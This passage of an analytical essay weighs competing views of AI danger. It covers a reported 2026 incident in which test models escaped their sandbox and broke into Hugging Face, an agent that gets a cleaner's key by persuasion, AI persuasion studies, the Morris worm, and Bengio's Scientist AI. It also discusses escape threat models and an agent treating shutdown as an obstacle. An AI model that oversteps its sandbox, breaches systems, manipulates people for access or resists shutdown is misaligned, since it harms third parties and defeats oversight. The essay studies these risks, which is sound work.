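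Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and the government gives him a lot of authority. Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups, and cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with outcomes among nations. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, but he doubts that training AI to be very good at tasks like coding gives it much power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

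Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as "a separate species", which the comparison with gorillas does. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. They argue that the property at stake is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that people increased theirs through knowledge and technology while their biology hardly changed. This is a good point against the gorilla comparison, because people with brains much like today's spent most of their history without metal tools, so individual intelligence can't fully explain human power. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

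The computer scientist Ernest Davis also questioned the comparison, in a review that the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small change in the brain gave people a huge gain in power. Davis answered that the much larger changes earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to mice, more intelligent but not in control of them.

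*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (September 2026), an essay on the blog Notes from the Circus, mainly criticizes how people use the gorilla comparison. The comparison conveys helplessness, but doesn't identify which capacities would put people in that position, or how a machine would turn those capacities into power over people who opposed it. Speakers move from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing" without arguing for each step. The essay takes instrumental convergence more seriously, but notes that the argument assumes a system that already pursues a goal. That argument doesn't establish that any particular model has a stable goal, or that the model could defeat every attempt to constrain it. The breadth argument does name a capacity, but its weakest step is the last one, from capacity to power over unwilling people.

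### Weak correlations and large gaps

Dwarkesh Patel's observation about physicists and presidents compares people with other people, and nearly everyone who competes for power already has the general abilities that gorillas lack. A commenter on his blog asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters a good deal for power, even though it explains little about which candidate wins.

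Intelligence could correlate only weakly with power among people and still have a very large effect outside the human range. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and the relationship is linear. Someone one standard deviation (15 IQ points) above average in intelligence can then expect to be only 0.3 standard deviations above average in power, a difference that family, charm and luck easily outweigh. The same relationship would put a system 20 standard deviations above average in intelligence at 6 above average in power, a level that about one person in a billion would reach if power followed a bell curve.

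Nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear that far out, and "20 standard deviations" may not mean anything if intelligence has no single scale. The calculation only shows that we can't tell from human careers what a much larger gap in intelligence would do, which removes an objection to the view but isn't evidence for it.

The positive evidence comes from other animals. A commenter on *Against intelligence*, another LessWrong post, replies to doubts about the usefulness of intelligence by asking what else explains the success of *Homo sapiens*. Patel's partial explanation is cooperation. But the authority and trust he describes depend on language, law and money, which gorillas can't take part in. General cognition may make cooperation on that scale possible, in which case his explanation partly relies on it.

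### Copies as a collective

AI systems might also find cooperation easier than people do. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even "merely human-level" AI could defeat humanity by coming to rival it in total population and resources. The essay compares this to a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. A reader's comment on Patel's essay makes a similar point about the savannah, where one human isn't very powerful but a large enough group is. On this reasoning, a single AI is already a group because it can copy itself and pass on its memories.

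In Hendrycks and colleagues' example, 10,000 copies of an AI, each working at 100 times human pace, would do the work of a million researchers if their efforts added up. They wouldn't, which is presumably why Hendrycks and colleagues then consider only a tenfold overall speed-up. Near-identical copies may have less reason than people to distrust each other, but they would share blind spots, and a safeguard that stopped one might stop them all.

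Copies also need chips to run on. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how capable AI systems are and how many chips are available to run them. Companies and governments own the chips, so a system that tried to run more copies than its owner allowed would have to gain access to someone else's, which again raises the question of whether it has the authority to use them.

The appeal to copies also changes the view it is used to defend, because if enough human-level copies could overpower humanity, no single copy has to be superhuman. The whole population may not count as one superintelligence either, since Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded groups such as companies.

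### Gaining influence by persuasion

*Intelligence as privilege escalation* uses the term "keyholder" for power that depends on who someone is, as opposed to a wizard's power, which usually comes from understanding how the world works. The cleaner at the records room is literally a keyholder. She can open the door regardless of how clever she is, and the any-means agent got the use of her key with one message. If AI can persuade people to lend it their authority, then Patel has described something that an AI would need to acquire and may be able to.

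Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

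The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
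|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. The other leads come from a pooled estimate.)

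The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and it was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

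In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

These results count against the idea that AI can't gain authority and trust. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for the unrestricted AI. The results give less support to the idea that general intelligence is what matters, because the AI's advantage apparently came from delivering a lot of information very quickly, which is closer to tirelessness than to cunning. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, neither of which is superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, so a system can evidently become superhuman at one kind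 of influence without being superhuman in general.

Changing someone's opinion is also far from gaining authority over them. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiments, no effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake. Repeated conversations might produce more lasting influence, but the experiments didn't test that.

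Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* raises another objection. It argues that the material world is now a tighter constraint than cognitive ability, since a smart machine might design a better mousetrap but couldn't make one. An AI that could reliably win people's help could still ask or pay somebody to make it.

### What the view predicts about a tenacious, ordinary system

If general intelligence is the danger, an agent like the one at the records room door will cause some trouble, possibly expensive, and then people will stop it. They can understand what it did, guess roughly what it will try next, and organise against it. More persistence should help it succeed more often at the kinds of things it can already do, but not at new kinds. Everitt and colleagues report an argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human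 at chess. Walsh was answering people who expect faster computers to become smarter than humans, and Everitt and colleagues don't find his case conclusive. But his argument works at least as well against the idea that more attempts would make an agent smarter than humans.

Supporters of the view have said much the same about particular systems. Soares and Yudkowsky answer "No" in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, because they worry about later systems that are smarter than people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ChaosGPT, an agent that someone had instructed to cause harm, as "impotent". Its goal was about as bad as a goal could be, but it lacked the ability to do much to achieve it.

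Hendrycks and colleagues, however, hold a qualified version of this view. They think one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a single capable agent without safeguards, and they see ChaosGPT as a hint of what a more sophisticated agent might attempt. They also describe a gradual route, in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until switching it off would wreck the economy. For that to happen, AI has to be useful enough that people depend on it, which takes less capability than outthinking everyone.

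If people noticed an agent of ordinary ability and tried hard to stop it but couldn't, that would be strong evidence against the view. A harder case for the view is one in which nobody tries to stop the agent. *Superintelligence 8* summarises an extreme version from Bostrom, who asked how capable a system would need to be to spread through much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about risks to its own survival, and unopposed. He concluded that human intelligence would be enough, as would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. A patient agent of ordinary ability can therefore achieve a great deal when unopposed, and superior intelligence matters largely because agents usually meet opposition. The prediction that people will stop the any-means agent assumes that someone notices what it is doing and has both the authority and the will to intervene,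 but at the records room the person with the authority had gone home.

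## The view that unchecked goal pursuit is the danger

The any-means agent got the lease because it had a goal, one method that worked, and too few limits on the methods it would use. People who see unchecked goal pursuit as the danger think those three things are enough for serious harm. An agent trying to get a hospital's records or the controls of a water plant would need to find only one way in, and it wouldn't have to know more physics or law than everyone else to do that.

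This partly answers the argument that ambitious goals require breadth. An agent that can handle half of all fields will almost never get past ten unrelated obstacles, but it has a 25% chance of getting past two. Taking over a country presumably involves many obstacles, while wrecking a company's files may involve only two, and a specialist could get past both if they are in its field.

The idea is older than current agents. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, wrote that AI "doesn't require superintelligence to pose important policy challenges". In Lee and colleagues' simulated offices, none of the models was superintelligent, and some kept to the rules under the same pressure that led others to break them. This gives some support to the emphasis on limits.

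### An alarmed version and a deflationary one

In the alarmed version of the view, dangerous systems therefore already exist, and it is a mistake to wait for superintelligence before acting. In the deflationary version, the harms are failures of engineering and supervision, people should fix them as such, and talk of superintelligence misdescribes them.

The two versions differ largely over which limits are missing. On the deflationary version, the missing limits are external, such as a lock, narrower permissions, or a person watching, and engineers know how to supply them. On the alarmed version, the system lacks internal limits, which nobody knows how to install reliably. A persistent system without internal limits will keep testing the external ones, and eventually one of them will be faulty.

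Most of the recent argument is about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published that September by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns in its subtitle that "we are losing control of AI agents".

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why an agent that only did its task should still worry people. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too is doing what it was told. Alexander thinks misalignment was always going to work like this, and that companies brought the problem back when they trained language models to succeed at long tasks.

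Alexander lists several mitigating factors: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and it may have set up the environment badly. He also cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has left its servers and is working to evade human control. Alexander puts the July incident in the first, milder category.

A column in ITWeb, a technology news site, argued in October 2026 that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can cause major harm even if it has no ambitions. It recommended investigating excessive permissions and exposed credentials. It also objected to the phrase "gone rogue", because people gave the system its permissions and the phrase makes it harder to hold them responsible. According to VUB, her university in Brussels, the mathematician Ann Dooms makes a related complaint about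 Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a series of "civilisations".

The subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* is "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." This is a fair objection to banning a future machine, but it doesn't apply to the alarmed version of this view, which is about systems that companies already run.

### Newport's argument

The computer scientist Cal Newport gives the most detailed deflationary version in two essays on his website. In the July 2026 essay, he explains that OpenAI had combined a model lacking the usual safeguards against hacking with a harness suited to hacking, and that nobody was checking the model's plans before the harness carried them out. He says that language models often produce odd plans, and that the plan in this case was one of them. He attributes the incident to OpenAI's "sloppiness" rather than to a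 rogue agent or a surprising new capability.

He cites Financial Times reporting that early tests had led to warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident", and that OpenAI's staff were not surprised when one happened. He concludes that cybersecurity workers should prepare for a new arms race, though the same tools will help them find and repair their own weak points, and that everyone else has little to worry about.

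Newport wrote again in September, after a public argument among AI researchers. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He dismissed the hope that models will design far better successors as a way to avoid the technical details.

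The essay then argues that belief in superintelligence does harm even if superintelligence never arrives, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. Newport compares the July tests to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway, hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a prize. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and thinks companies could avoid the mayhem by following ordinary safety practice. He wants outside intervention because he no longer trusts OpenAI and Anthropic to do so.

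Newport's diagnosis shifted between the essays. In July he stressed OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic over hacking ability. In September he stressed OpenAI's faith in superintelligence, though he allows that a planned share sale may have added pressure. All of these could be true, but they call for different remedies. A company racing for customers would cut the same corners even if nobody there believed in superintelligence. One reader objected that models from Meta and a Chinese developer had escaped their test environments too. If so, the eccentric beliefs of two companies can't be the whole explanation.

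His claim that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away" is the weakest part of his argument. The same reader pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. The best models scored under 2% on it early in 2026, and the reader says they had completely solved it by September. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI had designed, but 62.7% on the standard setup. Such rapid progress makes it hard to be confident about how many innovations remain, although neither score shows superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also has a stake in the question, has since declared that "Superintelligence is arriving".

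Newport could be wrong about how far away superintelligence is and still be right that OpenAI was careless. His reassurance depends more on that estimate, because if much more capable systems are coming, "more cyber mayhem" describes only the near future. A safety researcher who shares his doubts about language models made a similar point in a comment on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, saying that doubts about one method, or about the next five years, are no reason to stop discussing superintelligence.

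### Whether the system did what it was told

Several experts disagreed in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (July 2026) about whether the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it had not, because "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a system with malicious goals of its own. He said breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

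Separating the goal from the limits on how to pursue it resolves much of this dispute. The agent pursued the goal it was given, as Woodward says, but it also ignored limits everyone took for granted, as Hobbhahn says. OpenAI's position is closer to Hobbhahn's, since it described the models' actions in its August statement as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Newport observes that such systems are built to get round restrictions. This explains the behaviour, but a system built that way lacks the limits its owner wanted.

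The disagreement over OpenAI's conduct is harder to resolve. Newport calls the tests reckless, and Woodward says that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised to learn that OpenAI had only just begun monitoring whole sequences of actions, which he thinks should be standard. But Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said that tests of this kind were "totally normal" and that people had run them for years. He thinks the models had become capable enough for a failed test to reach real systems.

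Saxe also thinks that better planning could have limited the breach. Still, if he is right, the deflationary version needs to be amended to include the possibility that precautions adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next, and that engineers may learn this only after a breach.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, accepts both versions. In *A big week for AI denialism*, he argues that the companies are responsible for what their models do and that they don't fully control those models. (He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The two claims are compatible, since a company can be to blame for failing to contain a model that is itself dangerous.

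### The argument that the "super" lies in the equipment

Another deflationary argument accepts that AI could do enormous damage but denies that the cause should be called superintelligence. People mostly describe a superintelligence as having faster processing, more memory, knowledge that copies can share instantly, and authority over more machines. These amount to better equipment rather than a new kind of thinking.

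On this argument, the risk is an ordinary fault in a system that acts quickly and controls a great deal. The film computer HAL 9000, for example, is ordered both to complete its mission and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. The orders conflict, and HAL resolves the conflict by killing the crew. It needs no superhuman insight to do this, because it controls the life support. A person with equally bad judgement but no such control would have done far less harm, and others would have had time to step in.

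The deflationary writers disagree about how bad things could get, so rejecting the word "superintelligence" doesn't settle that question. Newport expects cyber mayhem that mostly concerns specialists, whereas under the equipment argument, damage could reach the scale of a civilisation before anyone notices the fault.

The argument is less successful against the word "superintelligence". Bostrom's definition concerns performance and doesn't require a new kind of thinking. His 2014 book includes a category called speed superintelligence, for a system that does what a human mind does but much faster. Another claim in the equipment argument is that people could understand anything an intelligent system produced, given enough time and a patient explanation. Perhaps they could, but the argument is itself a warning about speed, and an explanation that takes a month is little help against a system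 that acts in a second.

Seeing unchecked goal pursuit as the danger changes where people look for remedies. People know how to reduce a system's permissions, slow down its automatic actions and separate it from other systems, but nobody has a plan for outthinking a mind beyond human comprehension.

### The Morris worm

In 1988, a computer worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, showed how much trouble a persistent process can cause with no intelligence at all. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, escape notice, and use very little of each computer's processing time.

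That depended on how often it copied itself. Before settling on a computer, the worm checked for an existing copy and normally left the computer alone if the check came back positive. Morris feared that programmers would protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time the check came back positive. Any copy would disappear when its computer shut down, which usually happened every week or two, and he expected this to keep the number of copies low.

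Morris badly underestimated how many checks each computer would receive. With one check a day, for example, an infected computer would gain about one extra copy a week, and the shutdowns might keep pace. With 100 checks an hour, it would gain about 14 extra copies an hour, each of which would also check other machines. Computers filled up with copies until they slowed down or crashed. The rule against copying twice was the constraint that made the worm harmless, and Morris weakened it so that nobody could use it to stop the worm.

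GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, records the first sightings of the worm at 9 p.m. Eastern time. By early morning it was on thousands of computers.

Nobody knows exactly how many computers the Morris worm reached. Press accounts gave about 6,000, which the GAO traced to an estimate that the worm had reached 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone had apparently applied that percentage to the whole internet, then about 60,000 computers, although other sites didn't necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network arrived at 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, gives 3,000 to 6,000, and Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, says at least one computer in 20, which would be 3,000 or more. The Harvard researcher estimated the cost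 at between $100,000 and $10 million.

When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but it had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. Researchers at Berkeley published interim steps by 5 a.m., and by about 9 p.m. a group at Purdue had found a simpler method. Many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which made it harder to get the fix to them. By Friday evening, two days after the release, most sites were clear. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

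The worm could run on only two families of computer and had a fixed set of ways to break in, so once people closed those, it had no other way to spread. The harm still depended on intelligence, because Morris had found the weaknesses beforehand, but that intelligence didn't need to be at work when the harm happened. An AI agent differs because it can look for a new route after the old ones close.

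The defenders' success also looks less impressive on inspection. The worm did no lasting damage because Morris hadn't written it to do any. Experts told the GAO that with slight changes it could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. More than a month later, several software suppliers had still not sent out repairs. Spafford wrote in 2003 that the field still faced many of the same problems 15 years later, which is a reason to doubt that engineers will fix a harm just because it is called an engineering failure.

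### Whether defenders catch up

The main objection to both versions is that people learn. A system of limited ability may surprise its victims once, but they then study what it did and close the gap, as they did in 1988. *AI as Normal Technology* bases its whole approach to catastrophic risk on this kind of resilience. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security staff, draws mostly old lessons from the Hugging Face break-in, such as isolating anything that runs code and monitoring credentials. It says the new elements are the attacker's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes".

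The outcome in July partly supports the objection. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and according to Scientific American, the damage disclosed at the time was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets.

The first difficulty is speed. Roughly eight hours passed between the first sightings of the Morris worm and Berkeley's interim steps against it. In eight hours, a process that doubles every hour grows from one copy to 256, and one that doubles every half hour grows to 65,536, more than all the computers on the internet in 1988. In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread across most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about 15 minutes, too quickly for people to meet and agree on a response. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, as saying that the Hugging Face attack also went "far too fast for a human-driven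 response", so the company had to use its own AI.

Using AI helps defenders because only the ratio between the two speeds matters here. If they respond in four hours instead of eight, the faster process is back down to 256 copies. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* predicts that such automated defence will be essential, though Recorded Future is a security company. The report adds that defenders' own agents may also behave in unexpected ways.

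People also can't question or shut down a swarm of agents as easily as a single intruder. Platformer reports that the outside investigators of the July attack described a coordinated swarm. A reader of Newport's September essay argued that swarms working at machine speed could exploit small defects in banking and communications before anyone repaired them. He didn't think this required superintelligence.

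How much harm a process does before the repair depends on what it can access. A two-day response was tolerable when the worm only wasted computer time, but it would be useless against a process that could delete a bank's records in its first hour. Adaptation also protects people only if someone carries it out. In October 2026, Zvi's *AI #191* described a leak that revealed a critical flaw in PHP, software behind much of the web, a day before the fix was ready. He expected that many small websites would never recover. By November, his *AI #195* was reporting another rise in incidents, some of them because repairs installed in a rush had crashed the systems they were meant to protect.

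## The view that the danger lies in the combination

Some people accept that ability and unchecked goal pursuit both matter, but doubt that either alone leads to a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. They think about dangerous AI the way one might think about a website with an unrepaired flaw. An attacker needs the skill to use the flaw, a connection to the site, and a reason to attack it, and if any of these is missing, the flaw does no harm.

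### Three factors

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. They use "intelligence" to mean acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it. This is narrower than Legg and Hutter's definition, because a system can know a great deal without achieving anything. A person with locked-in syndrome may be intelligent but has no affordances.

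A system is goal-directed, in their sense, if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs by estimating each label's probability has no preference, but it would if its designers made one label count double.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs knowledge, the ability to act and goals to pose the dangers they describe. They conclude, crediting the AI researcher David Krueger, that removing any one of the three would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Developers could therefore limit just one of them.

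The analysis distinguishes the stopping agent from the other two at the records room, but it doesn't distinguish the rule-keeping agent from the any-means agent. The rule-keeping agent has an extra preference, not to lie, but is no less goal-directed. So the three factors leave no separate place for constraints. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on whether a system has goals at all because nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so that it reliably avoids unwanted behaviour.

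The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in 2022 work on AI risk, which they cite, is instead concerned with systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

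Two of Carlsmith's conditions, advanced capability and strategic awareness, fall mostly under what Bengio and colleagues call intelligence, and his list has no separate entry for access. Strategic awareness is a useful addition because a program could be very good at designing proteins without representing that someone might switch it off. The any-means agent plans and understands how a cleaner's key would help it, but it lacks advanced capability. Advanced capability requires competence at only some powerful tasks, so a system could meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions and still not be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition.

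### Whether the factors multiply or add

If a system needs all three factors to be dangerous, they should behave more like numbers multiplied together than like numbers added up. Suppose that each factor gets a score, and that developers cut goal-directedness to a tenth of its old value or remove it entirely. (All the numbers are invented.)

| How the factors combine | Danger before | Goal-directedness cut tenfold | Goal-directedness removed |
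|---|---|---|---|
| Product, 10 × 10 × 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Sum, 10 + 10 + 10 | 30 | 21 | 20 |
| Sum with unequal shares, 60 + 30 + 10 | 100 | 91 | 90 |

When the factors are multiplied, a tenfold cut in any one of them reduces the danger tenfold. The same cut barely reduces the danger in the last row, where developers would do better to work on whichever factor contributes 60.

Intelligence has no agreed scale, so probabilities are a safer way to express this view. Suppose a future system has a 50% chance of being able to escape human control. If it is able, there is a 20% chance that it tries, and if it tries, a 10% chance that its access lets it succeed. The overall risk of escape is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. If the chance that it tries were 2% instead of 20%, the overall risk would be 0.1%.

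That calculation covers only one route to harm, and the risks from separate routes roughly add. If there is also a 2% risk that someone uses the system to cause a disaster on purpose, the total is about 3%, and making the system ten times less likely to try to escape lowers the total only to about 2.1%. All three factors may be necessary, but a person who misuses a system supplies the goal and, as with the Morris worm, may supply the intelligence too.

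Cutting one factor may also fail if the other two can restore it, as when the any-means agent got to use the cleaner's key. If a clever, goal-directed system can regain half of the access it loses, restricting its access reduces the danger by much less than the multiplication suggests. The other two factors would not restore goal-directedness in this way, because a system that prefers no outcome over any other has no reason to acquire a goal, though people might still give it one. This seems to me the best argument for removing goals instead of access.

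### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, an intelligent AI with no goals. They would also give it very limited affordances, as a second safeguard in case the attempt to exclude goals fails.

The design starts by treating what people write as evidence, not as something to imitate. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses the design as one part of a wider system of checks, gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data would record that the company said this on a certain date, but would leave open whether the product is safe.

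A component called the world model then generates theories to explain the evidence. A theory gets more weight the better it fits the evidence and less the longer it is. Each additional bit of length halves the weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.

A second component, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a proposed action a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it no chance, the answer is 20%. A system that relied only on the second theory would estimate no chance of harm. There are too many theories to go through one by one, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the average.

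The system answers each question with no memory of earlier ones, and its output is only a probability. It therefore has nowhere to store a plan between questions.

Scientist AI could check the actions of other AI systems. Before the any-means agent sent its message to the cleaner, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the message broke the building's rules under some plausible reading of them. It could make this estimate without having goals about the rules or the lease. If the probability was above a set threshold, ordinary software would block the message.

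Bengio and colleagues expect the design to keep most of what makes AI useful for science. It could propose experiments that are likely to decide between competing theories, and people would run them. It could also predict how a deceptive agent would behave without being one. But it would not carry a job through to the end. For example, it might estimate an 85% chance that the landlord has a copy of the lease, but the manager would have to make the phone call.

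They plan to start by retraining an existing language model to estimate the risk of proposed actions. They want to train the full version from scratch, because current models have learned to imitate people, who have goals.

They also admit that Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent, and they would rely on further checks, security and law to prevent this. Someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. But if such a short loop can turn understanding into agency, the two may not have been very separate to begin with.

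### The objection that ability and wanting go together

Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the ability to complete long tasks is hardly separate from wanting things. At the time, language models were poor at long projects, such as large feats of engineering, and they didn't seem to want much. Soares thought these were more or less the same fact, because long projects run into surprises, and a system that completes them has to return to the same target after each one.

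He uses "wanting" to mean only this visible pattern of behaviour, and he makes no claim about feelings. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Some arithmetic helps Soares's case. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 10% chance of going wrong, a system that can't adapt will finish about 12% of the time. If it can recover from nine out of ten setbacks, it will finish about 82% of the time. Most of the improvement in its ability to do long tasks comes from getting back on course, which Soares calls wanting.

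He adds, with less argument, that a system may end up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people wanted good food, warmth and friends, and they eventually invented birth control. He shares the worry that a persistent system may treat shutdown as another obstacle.

If he is right, developers can't reduce a system's goal-directedness without also reducing its ability. The two would also rise together, and because they are multiplied, doubling both would make a system four times as dangerous, even with the same access.

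Commercial demand pushes in the same direction, since customers mostly want the lease, not an estimate of where it is. Bengio and colleagues accept this, saying that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only way out, and hope it will be easier if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits. Their design may also be harder to sell because it requires a different way of training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which uses Scientist AI as its example of safety by design, notes that most such approaches either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from how leading models are usually built.

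### Which part of the system does the wanting

One reply to Soares is that the whole system may want something even if its most intelligent part doesn't. Suppose an engineer building a bridge repeatedly asks a planning program what to do next, follows its advice, and reports the results. The engineer and the program together keep working toward the bridge despite floods and strikes, so in Soares's sense the pair wants a bridge. The program itself may want nothing, since it would answer just as well if the engineer asked how to take the bridge down.

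In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reply similarly to the worry that agents would outcompete a system without goals. Their Scientist AI can search databases, run code and gather information, but ordinary software directs these activities according to rules people can read. The learned part, which they call the Predictor, only makes predictions. Any goal the whole system has is written down where people can inspect and change it.

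I find this convincing as an answer to the claim that nobody can separate ability from wanting. It is less convincing about danger, because a planner plus a loop can do harm whether the goal is in the model or in the software around it. Readable software also doesn't guarantee a sensible goal. The 2026 paper doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. Such a system also might not keep up commercially with agents whose developers train them directly on getting results. Training the Predictor that way would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to exclude.

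Other replies accept that capable agents will want things. A later review of Soares's post calls the link between ability and wanting an important insight, though not a new one, and lists three ways in which things might still turn out well. An AI might want to finish its task but also want to act with integrity, and it might choose integrity when the two conflict. Its wants might be of a kind that never makes turning on its owners attractive. Or people might decide not to build AIs that carry out long projects on their own.

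The rule-keeping agent is an example of the first possibility, as are the models that mostly followed the rules in Lee and colleagues' simulated offices. But the tasks in those offices were shorter and had lower stakes than those Soares has in mind.

### What the 2026 paper proves

A system could still acquire goals by accident. For example, if developers rewarded a predictor for long-run accuracy, it could do well by making the world easier to predict. Even an honest forecast can change the outcome, since predicting that a bank will fail may start a run on it.

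The 2026 version of Scientist AI deals with this mainly through a training rule. Bengio and colleagues require that developers never reward, rank or select a Predictor based on what its predictions cause in the world. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. If one of its forecasts later causes a bank run, developers can add that event to a future version's data as another fact to explain, but they can't count it for or against the Predictor that made the forecast. The Predictor can still predict the effects of publishing a forecast, and the surrounding software can withhold that forecast.

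They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway:

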